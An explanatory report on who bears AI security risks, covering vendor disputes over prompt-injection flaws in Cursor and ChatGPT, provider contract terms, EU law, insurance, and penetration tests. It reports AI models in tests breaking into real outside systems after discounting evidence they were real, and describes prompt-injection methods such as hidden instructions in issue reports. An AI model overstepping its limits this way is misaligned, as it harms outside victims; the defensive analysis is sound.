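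Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* and an independent timeline by The Hacker News (2026) agree on what followed. Cursor's security chief replied a month later, explaining that an automated invitation to the company's private bounty program had failed. Mindgard submitted the report again, and the program closed it the next day as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the attack and confirmed on January 20 that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and heard nothing. It published the flaw on July 14.

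Cursor answered the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. It explained that it works under "a shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which projects, tools and outside content to open. Flaws that depend on malicious material already being present generally fall outside its bug bounty. Cursor pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and only if the project contained a program with a particular name. For customers who handle untrusted projects, it offered Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. It also admitted it should have replied to Mindgard sooner.

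The conditions are narrow from a user's point of view, but an attacker can easily meet them because the attacker chooses what goes into the project, and developers download strangers' code every day. However, Mindgard's evidence was older than its headline suggested. The newest version it had tested was from April, and it hadn't tested whether Workspace Trust stopped the attack.

The official record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), appeared on July 17 with a severity score of 8.8 under CVSS version 3. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported a patch by July 28. In August, Cursor confirmed that the editor no longer runs such a program when someone opens the folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. In the Cursor forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, staff said they had changed the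 behavior itself and weren't relying only on Workspace Trust.

Cursor therefore repaired a flaw it had declared out of scope, and this wasn't the only time. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another flaw, which let a project run commands before Cursor checked whether the user trusted it. Cursor fixed it in three days and then closed the report as "informative". The case also weakens Cursor's earlier answer to Mindgard, because a trust setting can't protect a user from code that runs before the check.

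The security company Cymulate had reported the same kind of flaw to other vendors, and The Hacker News compares their verdicts. GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity. Google agreed that the report was valid. OpenAI closed its report as not applicable, reasoning that an attacker who could replace the program must already have access to the computer. That misread the scenario, in which the attacker only supplies a project for the victim to download. None of the three had released a fix when Cymulate published its findings in June. Four vendors responded so differently to nearly the same flaw that a customer can't predict the verdict from the technical facts alone.

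The problem continued after Cursor's patch. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let a downloaded project run commands through seven AI coding agents. Four were still unpatched.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI acted differently when Check Point, another security company, found a way past Lockdown Mode. Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing, so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out.

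TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that the weakness was in ChatGPT's preview of web pages it has written. OpenAI had sandboxed the preview, but pop-up windows opened from it could escape the sandbox. Check Point found that an attacker could use these windows to extract data despite Lockdown Mode, and perhaps to steal passwords or deliver malware. OpenAI patched the flaw on its own servers before TechRadar's report of November 6, 2026, so users did not have to install anything.

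This case was easier for OpenAI to accept because it had built the preview, the sandbox and the setting, had told customers what the setting was for, and could fix the problem with a specific change to ordinary software. In the Claude case, the affected parts ran on the user's computer, the user had chosen the combination, and a fix would have meant deciding which tools Claude may use together.

The patch restored a limit on the damage from prompt injection but didn't make ChatGPT any better at recognizing an injection. OpenAI's decision is therefore consistent with the view that some model behavior can't be fixed as a bug. It also shows that a vendor can respond to such behavior by promising a boundary around the model and repairing that boundary when it fails.

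### The dispute over defaults

Vendors have a reasonable case for excluding some vulnerability reports. An editor that couldn't run code would be of little use to a programmer, and no vendor can inspect every project or tool its customers might choose. If vendors had to pay for every harm done through a user's own software, their vulnerability reporting programs would also fill with reports they couldn't act on.

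Their claim about models is fairly strong too. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro told The Decoder that current language models can't distinguish content from instructions, since both reach the model as text. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies in which every tested coding agent was vulnerable to prompt injection. Attacks that adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 85% of the time. A vendor that promised to fix prompt injection by the next release would be misleading its customers.

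But researchers mostly object to what vendors have built around the model. Anthropic chose to run its extensions without a sandbox and to let Claude pass text from any of them to any other, neither of which follows from the nature of language models. The flaw in Cursor doesn't either. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told The Hacker News that Cursor introduced it and that VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on, doesn't have it.

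Researchers also doubt that a user's permission means much in some of these products. Mindgard notes in a report on Antigravity that users had to declare a project trusted before they could use any core features, so agreeing was not much of a security decision. Vendors still rely on such prompts when they assess reports. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records that the vendor rejected the finding because it believed Workspace Trust should deal with it.

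Permission is even weaker when tools are combined. A user who installs ten tools makes ten decisions, but text can pass from any of the ten to any of the other nine, creating 90 possible routes. Users won't review all of these before making a routine request, but the vendor can block a whole class of routes at once, for example by requiring confirmation whenever outside text leads to a command.

Microsoft's rule for Windows is a partial precedent. When an attacker can combine a vulnerability with by-design behavior to do something worse, Microsoft rates the vulnerability by the worse result. But the rule applies only when there is a vulnerability, and in LayerX's case every part behaved as designed, so a vendor could follow the rule and still have nothing to rate.

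The researchers have a commercial interest in their findings. LayerX, Mindgard, Check Point, Cymulate and Tenable all sell security products or services, and a maximum score or a story about a negligent vendor is good publicity for them. A Security Boulevard article written by someone at another security company claims that AI vendors "almost universally" dismissed the company's reports, but gives no count. These interests are a reason to be careful with scores and user numbers. They matter less for whether an attack works, because others can test that, as HackerOne did with Mindgard's attack.

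On balance, the researchers seem right about defaults, and the vendors seem right about users' deliberate choices. A user who turns off a safeguard after reading a clear warning should be responsible for much of what follows. If the product came without the safeguard, or won't work until the user gives it up, the vendor decided to leave the user unprotected. The Security Boulevard article proposes a similar division for tools and plugins, in which vendors enforce sandboxes and permissions and customers vet what they install. By that standard, Anthropic would be responsible for the missing sandbox, and the user for installing a tool that can run commands.

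The retailer can't always take the customer's side in this argument, because it is the vendor to its own shoppers. Its assistant reads delivery notes that shoppers write and can call a function that pays refunds, and the retailer's developers designed this combination.

### How both sides can exclude the same threat

Suppose the retailer's developers write the support assistant in an AI code editor. Their threat model covers the assistant, and they assume that their development tools are secure. The editor's vendor, in its own threat model, assumes that customers open only projects they trust. A developer then downloads a stranger's sample project and opens it to see how it handles refunds, and a program hidden in the project runs and copies the API key.

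Neither threat model contains a mistake, but the key can still be stolen because each depends on an assumption that its author left to the other party. A reviewer who read only one of them would find a sensible reason for excluding the threat and a plausible party to handle it.

When a vendor excludes a risk, it is in effect telling customers to check projects before opening them or turn on the restricted mode. That instruction reduces the risk only if it reaches someone who can follow it. Anthropic gave its reply about Desktop Extensions to LayerX, and many users would have learned of it only because LayerX published it. Cursor explained its position on a forum seven months after Mindgard's report. Vendors may not publicize even the flaws they accept as valid. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid bounties for flaws in AI agents without announcing the flaws.

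The retailer's developer had probably never seen the vendor's scope rules, and the manager responsible for the key didn't know that anyone had opened the project. It is therefore hard to argue, as a vendor might, that customers accept these risks when they install the product. No one owns the risk unless a contract or an insurer covers the loss.

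## What contracts, law and insurance add

Doing a security task and paying when it fails are separate obligations. A cloud company may patch its servers every week under a contract that leaves its customers with most of the loss if an intruder gets in. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework assigns the tasks but leaves liability for losses to contracts and the law. The retailer has to read its providers' terms to find out what a failure would cost it.

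### Four clauses in three providers' terms

A retailer of ordinary size usually accepts a provider's standard terms by clicking a button or just using the service. The four clauses that matter most for its three threats determine who is responsible for the use of the account's credentials, what the provider promises about security, the most it will pay if it breaks a promise (the liability cap), and in which lawsuits by outsiders it will cover the retailer's costs (the indemnity).

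The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June, and the services agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025. OpenAI has since replaced its agreement with one dated January 1, 2026. The new agreement keeps the same cap, according to the *OpenAI Business Terms* page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

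| Clause | Anthropic | AWS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The customer answers for all activity under its account | The same, even for unauthorized activity, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement | The customer answers for all activity under its account |
| Security promise | At least reasonable care for the customer's content | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures to help customers secure their content | A published list of security measures, plus audit reports on request once a year |
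| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amounts paid over 12 months for the service involved | Amounts paid in the previous 12 months, with no cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |

The AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic terms all put the risk of a stolen key on the customer. The exception for AWS's own breach could help the retailer, but it would need to show how the thief got the key, and even Microsoft couldn't establish that for some of the keys in its lawsuit. The liability caps in the AWS and OpenAI terms don't limit what a customer owes in fees. Anthropic's cap applies to "damages", and an unpaid bill is probably an ordinary debt, so the result is likely the same. A customer has 30 days from the date of an OpenAI invoice to dispute it, which is another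 reason for somebody to read the invoices.

AWS promises reasonable security measures, but the same agreement disclaims any warranty that a customer's content will be secure. A breach therefore doesn't prove that AWS broke its promise. The retailer would have to show that the measures were unreasonable, and AWS would hold most of the evidence. OpenAI's promise is easier to test because it lists measures, and a customer can ask whether each one was in place. But OpenAI can change the list, and a customer who thinks a change seriously weakens security has five business days to give notice and leave.

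Besides capping liability, the contracts exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts its exclusion if it breaks its security or confidentiality promises, so the retailer could then claim for lost sales, but the cap would still limit the total. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* also makes it liable for the companies that process customers' data on its behalf, subject to the limits in the main agreement. The retailer could therefore claim from OpenAI instead of pursuing a supplier it has never heard of, such as the cloud company behind one of the Fireworks breaches.

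A powerful buyer may not get a higher cap. The US government's version of the OpenAI agreement, approved in April 2026, keeps the 12-month cap but adds exceptions for fraud and for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. It also removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, probably because US law limits federal agencies' power to make such open-ended promises.

Ordinary customers do owe indemnities. An AWS customer must cover AWS against outsiders' claims about activity under its account, and an OpenAI customer must cover OpenAI against claims related to the customer's application. Neither obligation is subject to the cap. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and covers claims about the customer's data and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules. Suppose a thief used the retailer's AWS account to make sexual images of a celebrity, as the Storm-2139 group did with Azure keys, and the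 celebrity sued AWS. AWS could ask the retailer to pay for its defense.

### Whether any clause covers poisoned training data

None of the three agreements mentions poisoned training data. Anthropic's indemnity covers the data it used to train its models, but only for claims that this data violated intellectual property rights. Anthropic would defend the retailer if a novelist sued because their novel was in the training set, but the indemnity wouldn't apply if a shopper sued because a poisoned document had taught the assistant to give dangerous advice.

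OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity to model output, but only for intellectual property claims. This coverage does not apply if, for example, the customer ignored a relevant safety feature or combined the infringing output with another company's product. Beta services get no indemnity.

The retailer's best argument would probably be OpenAI's warranty that its services match their documentation "in all material respects". A model that misbehaves whenever a trigger appears might break this warranty, depending on the documentation. But the retailer would first have to prove that poisoning was the cause, and the same agreement makes customers "solely responsible" for how they use a model's output. Anthropic likewise leaves customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose and needs human review. If a provider knew a model was poisoned and sold it anyway, OpenAI's exception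 for gross negligence might remove the liability cap. A provider that screened its data carefully but missed 250 poisoned documents would be in a much stronger position.

Providers have a reason to limit their liability for a poisoned model, because the harm depends on what customers connect to it. A provider that earns two cents a request can't sensibly guarantee every customer's refund system. That justifies a cap on liability, but it doesn't explain why the terms contain no promise about poisoning. A provider could promise to screen its training data and to warn customers when it discovers a poisoned source, without taking responsibility for their refunds.

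### How much of the loss returns to the retailer

The retailer in the earlier example spent $7,200 a month on its assistant, so after a full year the cap would be $86,400. The theft of its key cost $122,000 when nobody noticed until Monday. Suppose the poisoned model pays out $50,000 in undeserved refunds because the retailer hasn't yet introduced its approval rule. Suppose also that the attack on the host lets an intruder copy shoppers' details from the prompts. The retailer then spends $300,000 on investigators, lawyers and notices to shoppers, and loses $200,000 in sales.

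| Threat | Loss | Most the provider would owe | Least that returns to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | $122,000 | $0 | $122,000 |
| Attack on the host | $500,000 | $86,400 | $413,600 |
| Poisoned model | $50,000 | Probably $0 | Probably $50,000 |

The middle row optimistically assumes that the retailer can prove the provider broke a security promise, and that the arbitrator treats the cost of notices and investigators as a direct loss. A retailer that had opened its account three months earlier would face a cap of only $21,600. The first row assumes that the thief didn't get in through a failure by AWS or another provider, and that nobody grants a discretionary refund.

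The table leaves out losses from suspended service. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes its services are under attack, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. AWS can continue to charge fees during a suspension.

The retailer might try to pass some of the loss on to shoppers through its own terms. In 2025 ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, advised companies building on a model to carry the provider's conditions through to their own customers. Anthropic, for example, requires companies to tell users that they shouldn't rely on factual statements without checking them. Such a notice may not protect the retailer much. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, although the correct policy was elsewhere on its website.

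### Security duties under EU and UK law

Legislation can impose duties that no provider would offer in its standard terms. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning where appropriate. The duty falls on the system's "provider", which the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. A retailer that built a hiring tool on a rented model could therefore be responsible for defending the tool against poisoning in data the retailer had never seen.

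Article 25 requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

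A support assistant isn't normally high-risk, so the retailer benefits more from Article 53, which has applied since August 2025. It requires companies that release general-purpose models to give documentation to those who build systems on them, including the type and origin of the training data and how the company selected it. The retailer could use this documentation to choose a supplier, but not to rule out poisoned data. Models released under a free, open-source license are exempt unless they are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

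These duties may also be hard to meet. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that language models used to build security infrastructure have inherent weaknesses that conflict with EU security obligations, and make even basic traceability difficult. If so, a regulator might find a breach without anyone being able to trace its cause. Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, and the Act doesn't compensate businesses that lost money. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made AI liability claims easier.

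The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will have to check third-party components, including open-source ones, and report any flaws they find to the components' maintainers. They will also have to sell products in a secure default configuration, with a limited exception for products made to order. The default requirement bears directly on the dispute over AI coding tools, because a code editor is a product with digital elements. A vendor could still let users turn a safeguard off, but shipping the editor with it off would be harder to justify.

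The reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

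How much this helps the retailer depends on what it sells and buys. An ordinary shopping website isn't a product under the Act, but a shopping app that customers download probably is, which would make the retailer its manufacturer. The Act covers remote processing only if the manufacturer designed or commissioned it, so a model rented on someone else's servers is largely excluded. Another law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents.

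The UK relies on a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which its government published in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. The code and the standard both divide duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators embed it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control permissions and the use of data. The retailer would be both a developer and a system operator, because it wrote the assistant and runs it.

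One provision of the code deals with exclusions more directly than anything in the EU laws. When developers identify a threat they can't resolve, they must tell system operators, who can then include it in their own threat models and inform end-users. A vendor that followed this rule would tell its customers which attacks it had declined to handle. The rule doesn't help with threats the developer never identified. Since the code is voluntary, the retailer would need to write the standard into its contract to make it enforceable.

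### Whose losses the Product Liability Directive compensates

The revised Product Liability Directive, unlike the AI Act, lets injured people claim compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

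Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property unless its owner used it exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the owner didn't use professionally. None of the losses in the retailer's table qualifies, because a company suffered them and they consist of bills, refunds and lost sales.

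The retailer may instead be a defendant. Suppose a poisoned model tells a shopper to use a heater in a way that burns down the kitchen. The shopper could sue the retailer as the maker of the assistant, the model provider as the maker of a defective component, or both, and each would be liable for the full damage. Neither could reduce what it owes by pointing to the attacker's part in the damage, or rely on contract terms that exclude liability. Under the directive, courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers could matter a great deal in poisoning cases, where the provider holds nearly all the evidence.

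The kitchen case isn't certain to succeed. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the defendants might argue that bad advice is only information. The shopper would reply that the software that produced the advice was defective. The shopper's argument would be easier to make if the software had caused the damage directly, for example by turning the heater on.

### What insurers cover and exclude

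An insurer could take on much of the risk that the contracts return to the retailer. Most businesses have general liability insurance, which covers claims of injury, property damage and some harms from advertising. In January 2026, new standard wording from Verisk, whose forms many US insurers use, gave insurers the option to exclude such claims when they arise out of generative AI. The retailer should check its policy at renewal, because it might have expected this insurance to cover a loss like the heater claim.

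Some insurers have written broader exclusions. WR Berkley drafted an "absolute" one, for policies that cover directors and professional errors, that excludes claims based on almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. These requests show what insurers want to be able to exclude, but we can't tell from them how many policies contain AI exclusions.

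Poisoning is awkward to insure because one mistake by a model provider could affect all its customers at once, whereas burglaries don't usually happen to thousands of shops on the same day. If 10,000 businesses used a poisoned model and each lost $50,000, the claims would total $500 million.

Cyber insurance looks more promising for the other two threats, since key theft and intrusion resemble claims that insurers already pay. Coalition, a US insurer unrelated to the Coalition for Secure AI, offers cover for charges that a thief runs up on a company's online services. In 2024 it also added wording to confirm that security failures include those caused by AI. Policies often set a lower limit for particular kinds of loss. If the retailer's policy paid up to $100,000 for fraudulent use of its services, after a $10,000 deductible, the retailer would recover $100,000 of the $122,000 bill and pay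 the other $22,000 itself.

A few insurers explicitly cover AI failures. In October 2024, AXA XL announced an extension to its cyber policies that includes data poisoning, but designed it for companies that develop their own generative models. In 2025, Armilla, an insurance startup, began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A retailer that rents its model might get more from Armilla's type of cover, provided that the policy pays for the retailer's own losses as well as claims by others. Otherwise, the undeserved refunds could go uninsured, because a cyber insurer might argue that nobody broke into the retailer's systems, and crime policies often exclude money that a company hands over voluntarily.

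When a company applies for insurance, some of its threat model's assumptions also become statements to the insurer. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Before the retailer writes on its application that only its own server holds the key, someone should check that this is true.

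### Outsiders with no contract

Many of the people whom an AI failure can hurt have no contract with the company that trained the model. A shopper, for example, has a contract only with the retailer, and OpenAI specifies that its agreement gives no rights to third parties. EU data protection law partly fills this gap. If a breach results from a violation of that law, the people whose data leaked can claim compensation from the retailer or from the provider that processed the data for it. Either can be liable for the whole damage, and the one that pays can then recover a share from the other.

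In 2026, AI models broke into the real systems of several outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such cases involving Claude models. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had too.

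These victims did not have to be customers, and they could not have avoided the threat by choosing another supplier. Suppose one of the models had entered the retailer's order database. The main US law against computer intrusion lets victims sue, but it generally requires that the defendant intended the unauthorized access. A tester who believed the target was simulated could deny that intent. The retailer would probably do better with a negligence claim, since connecting a hacking test to the internet is an ordinary human mistake. It might still struggle to recover lost sales, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

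The Cloud Security Alliance's *Downwind AI Escapes* (2026) compares such escapes to industrial accidents. If courts accept the comparison, developers could face strict liability, which in some legal systems makes a company pay for harm caused by an abnormally dangerous activity even if it took reasonable care. A developer would reply that testing a model in a properly closed environment isn't abnormally dangerous, and that the fault lay in how someone set up these tests. That reply would help it against strict liability but would come close to admitting negligence.

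Unlike a customer, an outsider never agreed to a cap on what it can recover. In the earlier example, the retailer could recover at most $86,400 if an intruder reached its data through its provider's servers. If a model under test broke into the retailer's own database and caused the same damage, a successful negligence claim would not be subject to that cap. In either case, the retailer's cyber insurer might pay first and then pursue the company at fault, but an insurer that takes over a customer's claim is normally bound by the same cap.

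## How unowned risks are found

The retailer's providers, insurer and staff have each taken on some of its risks, but in separate documents that nobody has compared. To find the risks that none of them has taken on, someone at the retailer has to check each threat against those documents. The threats excluded from the threat model are a good place to start, because the team has already identified them.

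### A procedure for each exclusion

The steps below use the exclusion "hosting is out of scope" as an example.

1. Rewrite the exclusion as an assumption that could turn out to be false. Here it becomes "no intruder can read or alter our prompts on the machines that run the model".
2. Name the party that must make the assumption true. For a hosted model, this is the platform provider.
3. Check that this party has agreed to do so. A published responsibility matrix may suggest who should do the work, but the retailer needs a sentence in a contract or, for a colleague, a signed note.
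4. Check that the party is able to do it. The platform provider controls its own machines, but it may have to wait for a chip maker to repair a flaw in the processors.
5. Ask for evidence that the party does it, such as an auditor's report that covers the service the retailer uses.
6. Find out what the retailer would receive if the party failed, and what it would have to prove to get it.
7. Have a named person accept whatever risk is left, with an amount and a date for looking at it again.

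Poisoned training data fails at step 3, because the Anthropic, AWS and OpenAI terms don't mention it. The retailer can't make a provider agree, but it can look for another provider or an insurer, limit the damage in its own code, or take the whole risk to step 7.

The person in step 7 needs authority over the money the company would lose, which the developers may not have. A manager's refusal to sign is also useful, because it shows that the company isn't willing to accept the risk and should change the assistant.

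### The basic test

Once the team has done this for every threat on its list, it can find the unowned ones with a little set arithmetic. Let T be the set of threats that the team has considered. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the sets of threats that each party has accepted, where accepting a threat means agreeing to reduce it, to pay for it or to bear it knowingly. The unowned threats are

U = T − (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ),

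which is everything the team considered minus everything that at least one party has accepted.

The result depends on how finely the team divides its threats. If "stolen key" is a single entry, it drops out of U as soon as the developers agree to store the key safely, even if nobody has agreed to stop a thief from running up charges. The team should list the theft, the charges, and the outage that follows if the provider suspends the account separately.

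### Three gaps the test misses

An *owner without the means* has accepted a threat but can't do much about it, so in practice nobody owns the threat. Google held the Mexican startup with the $82,314 bill responsible for its key, but Google didn't offer a spending cap at the time. A party that has agreed to pay needs enough money to do so, and a startup that normally spent $180 a month may not have had it.

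An *owner without evidence* has agreed to do the work and may be doing it, but can't or won't show that to the people who depend on the work. Certificates are weaker evidence than they look. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that certification against ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, shows that an organization has a management system, not that it is secure. The software company SolarWinds held that certificate and a SOC 2 report the whole time its software build system was compromised.

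Missing evidence doesn't prove that nobody did the work, though. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found that 77.1% showed no evidence of the post-release monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires. The paper calls this non-compliance, but it also warns that a lack of public documents may reflect only a lack of reporting. Article 72 also didn't yet apply to anyone when the paper appeared in May 2026. The 77.1% is better understood as the share of incidents in which an outsider couldn't find any sign of monitoring. Whether or not the monitoring happened, a customer can't rely on it without seeing evidence.

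The other party can break a *promise without a remedy* at little cost. The platform provider in the earlier example promised reasonable security, but its liability cap left the retailer to bear at least $413,600 of a $500,000 loss.

The table applies the test and the three gaps to the retailer. The commitments are illustrative, and the platform provider in this version offers spending alerts but no cap.

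| Threat | Model provider | Platform provider | Retailer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the key from the retailer's server | No role | No role | Developers have agreed to protect it and can show how | Owned |
| A thief runs up charges with the key | No role | Sends alerts, but won't stop or refund the spending | Has agreed to pay, under the provider's terms | Owner without the means |
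| Someone alters the model's files after release | Signs the files | Has agreed to check the signatures, but shows no report | Nobody has signed | Owner without evidence |
| An intruder copies shoppers' details from the host | No role | Promises reasonable security, up to $86,400 | Nobody has signed | Promise without an adequate remedy |
| A poisoned model pays improper refunds | Promises nothing | Promises nothing | Nobody has signed | Unowned |

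Only the poisoned model is in U, so a manager who relied on the basic test would miss the other three problems, which have different solutions. A provider with a hard spending cap would let the retailer stop a thief's spending, and an audit report could cover the signature checks. No provider is likely to raise its liability cap for a customer of this size, so the retailer would do better to send fewer shoppers' details to the model.

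### The loss that stays with the retailer

Whoever signs in step 7 will want a figure. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) observes that the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework for AI and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, all call for risk assessments without prescribing how to do them. A simple measure that takes account of contracts and insurance is

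retained yearly loss = probability × (loss − recovery),

where the probability is the chance of the event in one year and the recovery is what the retailer gets back from providers and insurers. The losses below come from the earlier examples, and the probabilities are invented.

| Threat | Probability | Loss | Recovery | Retained yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges on a stolen key, uninsured | 2% | $122,000 | $0 | $2,440 |
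| Charges on a stolen key, insured | 2% | $122,000 | $100,000 | $440 |
| Shoppers' details copied from the host | 1% | $500,000 | $86,400 | $4,136 |
| Improper refunds from a poisoned model | 0.5% | $50,000 | $0 | $250 |

The full recovery from the host's provider again assumes that the retailer can prove a broken promise. If it has a one-in-four chance of doing so, the expected recovery is $21,600 and the retained loss rises by only $648 a year, to $4,784. If the retailer sent the model fewer details, so that a breach would cost $200,000 instead of $500,000, it would save $3,000 a year even with the full recovery.

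The person who signs should see the possible loss in a single year as well as the annual average, because these averages can mislead. A retained loss of $4,136 a year sounds affordable, but in any given year the retailer would lose either nothing or at least $413,600, which could close a small business.

Nobody has good data on how often poisoned models cause losses, so the 0.5% is a guess. The retailer can instead start with the cost of a control and calculate how likely the loss must be to justify it. If a control costs $1,000 a year and would prevent the whole $50,000 loss, it pays for itself when the yearly probability is above 2%. A manager may find it easier to judge whether 2% is plausible than to estimate a probability from scratch.

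### The coalition's playbook and the alliance's questionnaire

The Coalition for Secure AI publishes a playbook with its framework, in phases of 30 days, 90 days and 12 months. In the first week, a company lists its AI systems, sorts its suppliers by role and uses the responsibility matrices to find unclear boundaries. In the second week, it reads its contracts and checks past incidents to see whether people knew who was responsible. For each gap, it fills in a short form with the layer, current state, severity, main responsible party, deadline and any dependence on others.

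The form covers the first two steps of the procedure well. It has no space to record whether the responsible party has agreed, what the customer receives if that party fails, or who accepts the remaining risk, but a company could easily add these. The playbook's measures of success for the first week are also mostly about paperwork. A company meets them by mapping all its AI systems to the framework's layers, sorting its suppliers and rating each gap's severity, even if every gap is still open.

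Under the playbook, a company should have updated its suppliers' contracts by about the end of the second month. A retailer that clicked to accept standard terms can't do this, but it could still fill in the form for its own use and pass the open gaps to whoever signs in step 7.

For step 5, a customer can use the coalition's evidence lists to decide what to request. A platform provider should be able to supply a summary of its penetration tests and its commitments on response times during incidents. A model provider should supply the results of adversarial tests and a list of the software components it uses. The coalition also expects companies to produce their own evidence. If an agent acts without approval, its operator should test the kill switch every month or after each deployment. The retailer's agent issues small refunds without approval, so somebody should switch off the refund function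 once a month and check that refunds stop. This test is better evidence than a written policy because it shows whether the switch works.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) comes with a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, that providers can use to assess themselves and customers can use to assess providers. Its instructions include rules on ownership, evidence and documentation, and providers can submit their answers to the alliance's STAR registry. The registry helps small customers because a large provider would probably ignore their questions but may already have answered the same ones there.

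Level 1 of the registry accepts self-assessments, so an entry can show the retailer which duties a provider acknowledges, but it is weak evidence that the provider performs them. An answer in the registry also isn't automatically a term of the contract, so the retailer should ask whether the agreement refers to it.

### Exercises and tests that cross company lines

Some gaps are hard to see by reading documents because each document depends on someone at another company responding. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and explain what they would do. The coalition's playbook schedules these exercises for the third month of implementation, along with tests of how well a company and its suppliers coordinate.

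The retailer could base the exercise on its own Friday-evening key theft. The exercise should establish who sees the alert, whether that person can revoke the key without a colleague's login, and whether anyone checks the inbox that receives the provider's security notices. Ideally the provider's staff would take part, but a large provider is unlikely to send anyone to a small customer's exercise, so the retailer may have to file a support request and time the reply instead. In the illustrative theft, the thief spent $2,000 an hour, so responding four hours sooner would save $8,000.

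The retailer can also test some assumptions if it stays within its own account. A developer could send a request with the company's key from a home connection to check that the provider rejects it. If the provider offers a spending cap, the team could set it to $20 on a spare project and see whether requests stop at $20 or several hours later. These tests are useful because the retailer configures each control and the provider enforces it, so neither company's documents show whether the control works.

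A retailer would need the provider's permission to test an attack on the provider's own servers, and it can rarely get that permission. Testers who work with a product's developers can test much more.

### What two penetration tests found

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, by a team at IBM Research, describes two tests from 2025 on proprietary AI agents. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

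The first system was an assistant that diagnoses problems reported on GitHub and proposes changes to the code. The testers had its source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack. They considered an attacker who could only view a project and report problems, and another who could also change the project's code.

Even the weaker attacker could hide instructions in a problem report so that the assistant read them but a human reviewer saw an ordinary report. The hidden text could corrupt the assistant's proposed fixes and make the assistant run commands on its host machine. From there, the testers reached cloud storage containing copies of other projects that used the assistant.

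The second system was a platform where customers build their own chatbot agents. The testers, acting as an ordinary customer, found that the platform ran customers' code with very little isolation. They found security certificates and details of internal services. They also found files from earlier sessions, which meant that one user might be able to read another's data.

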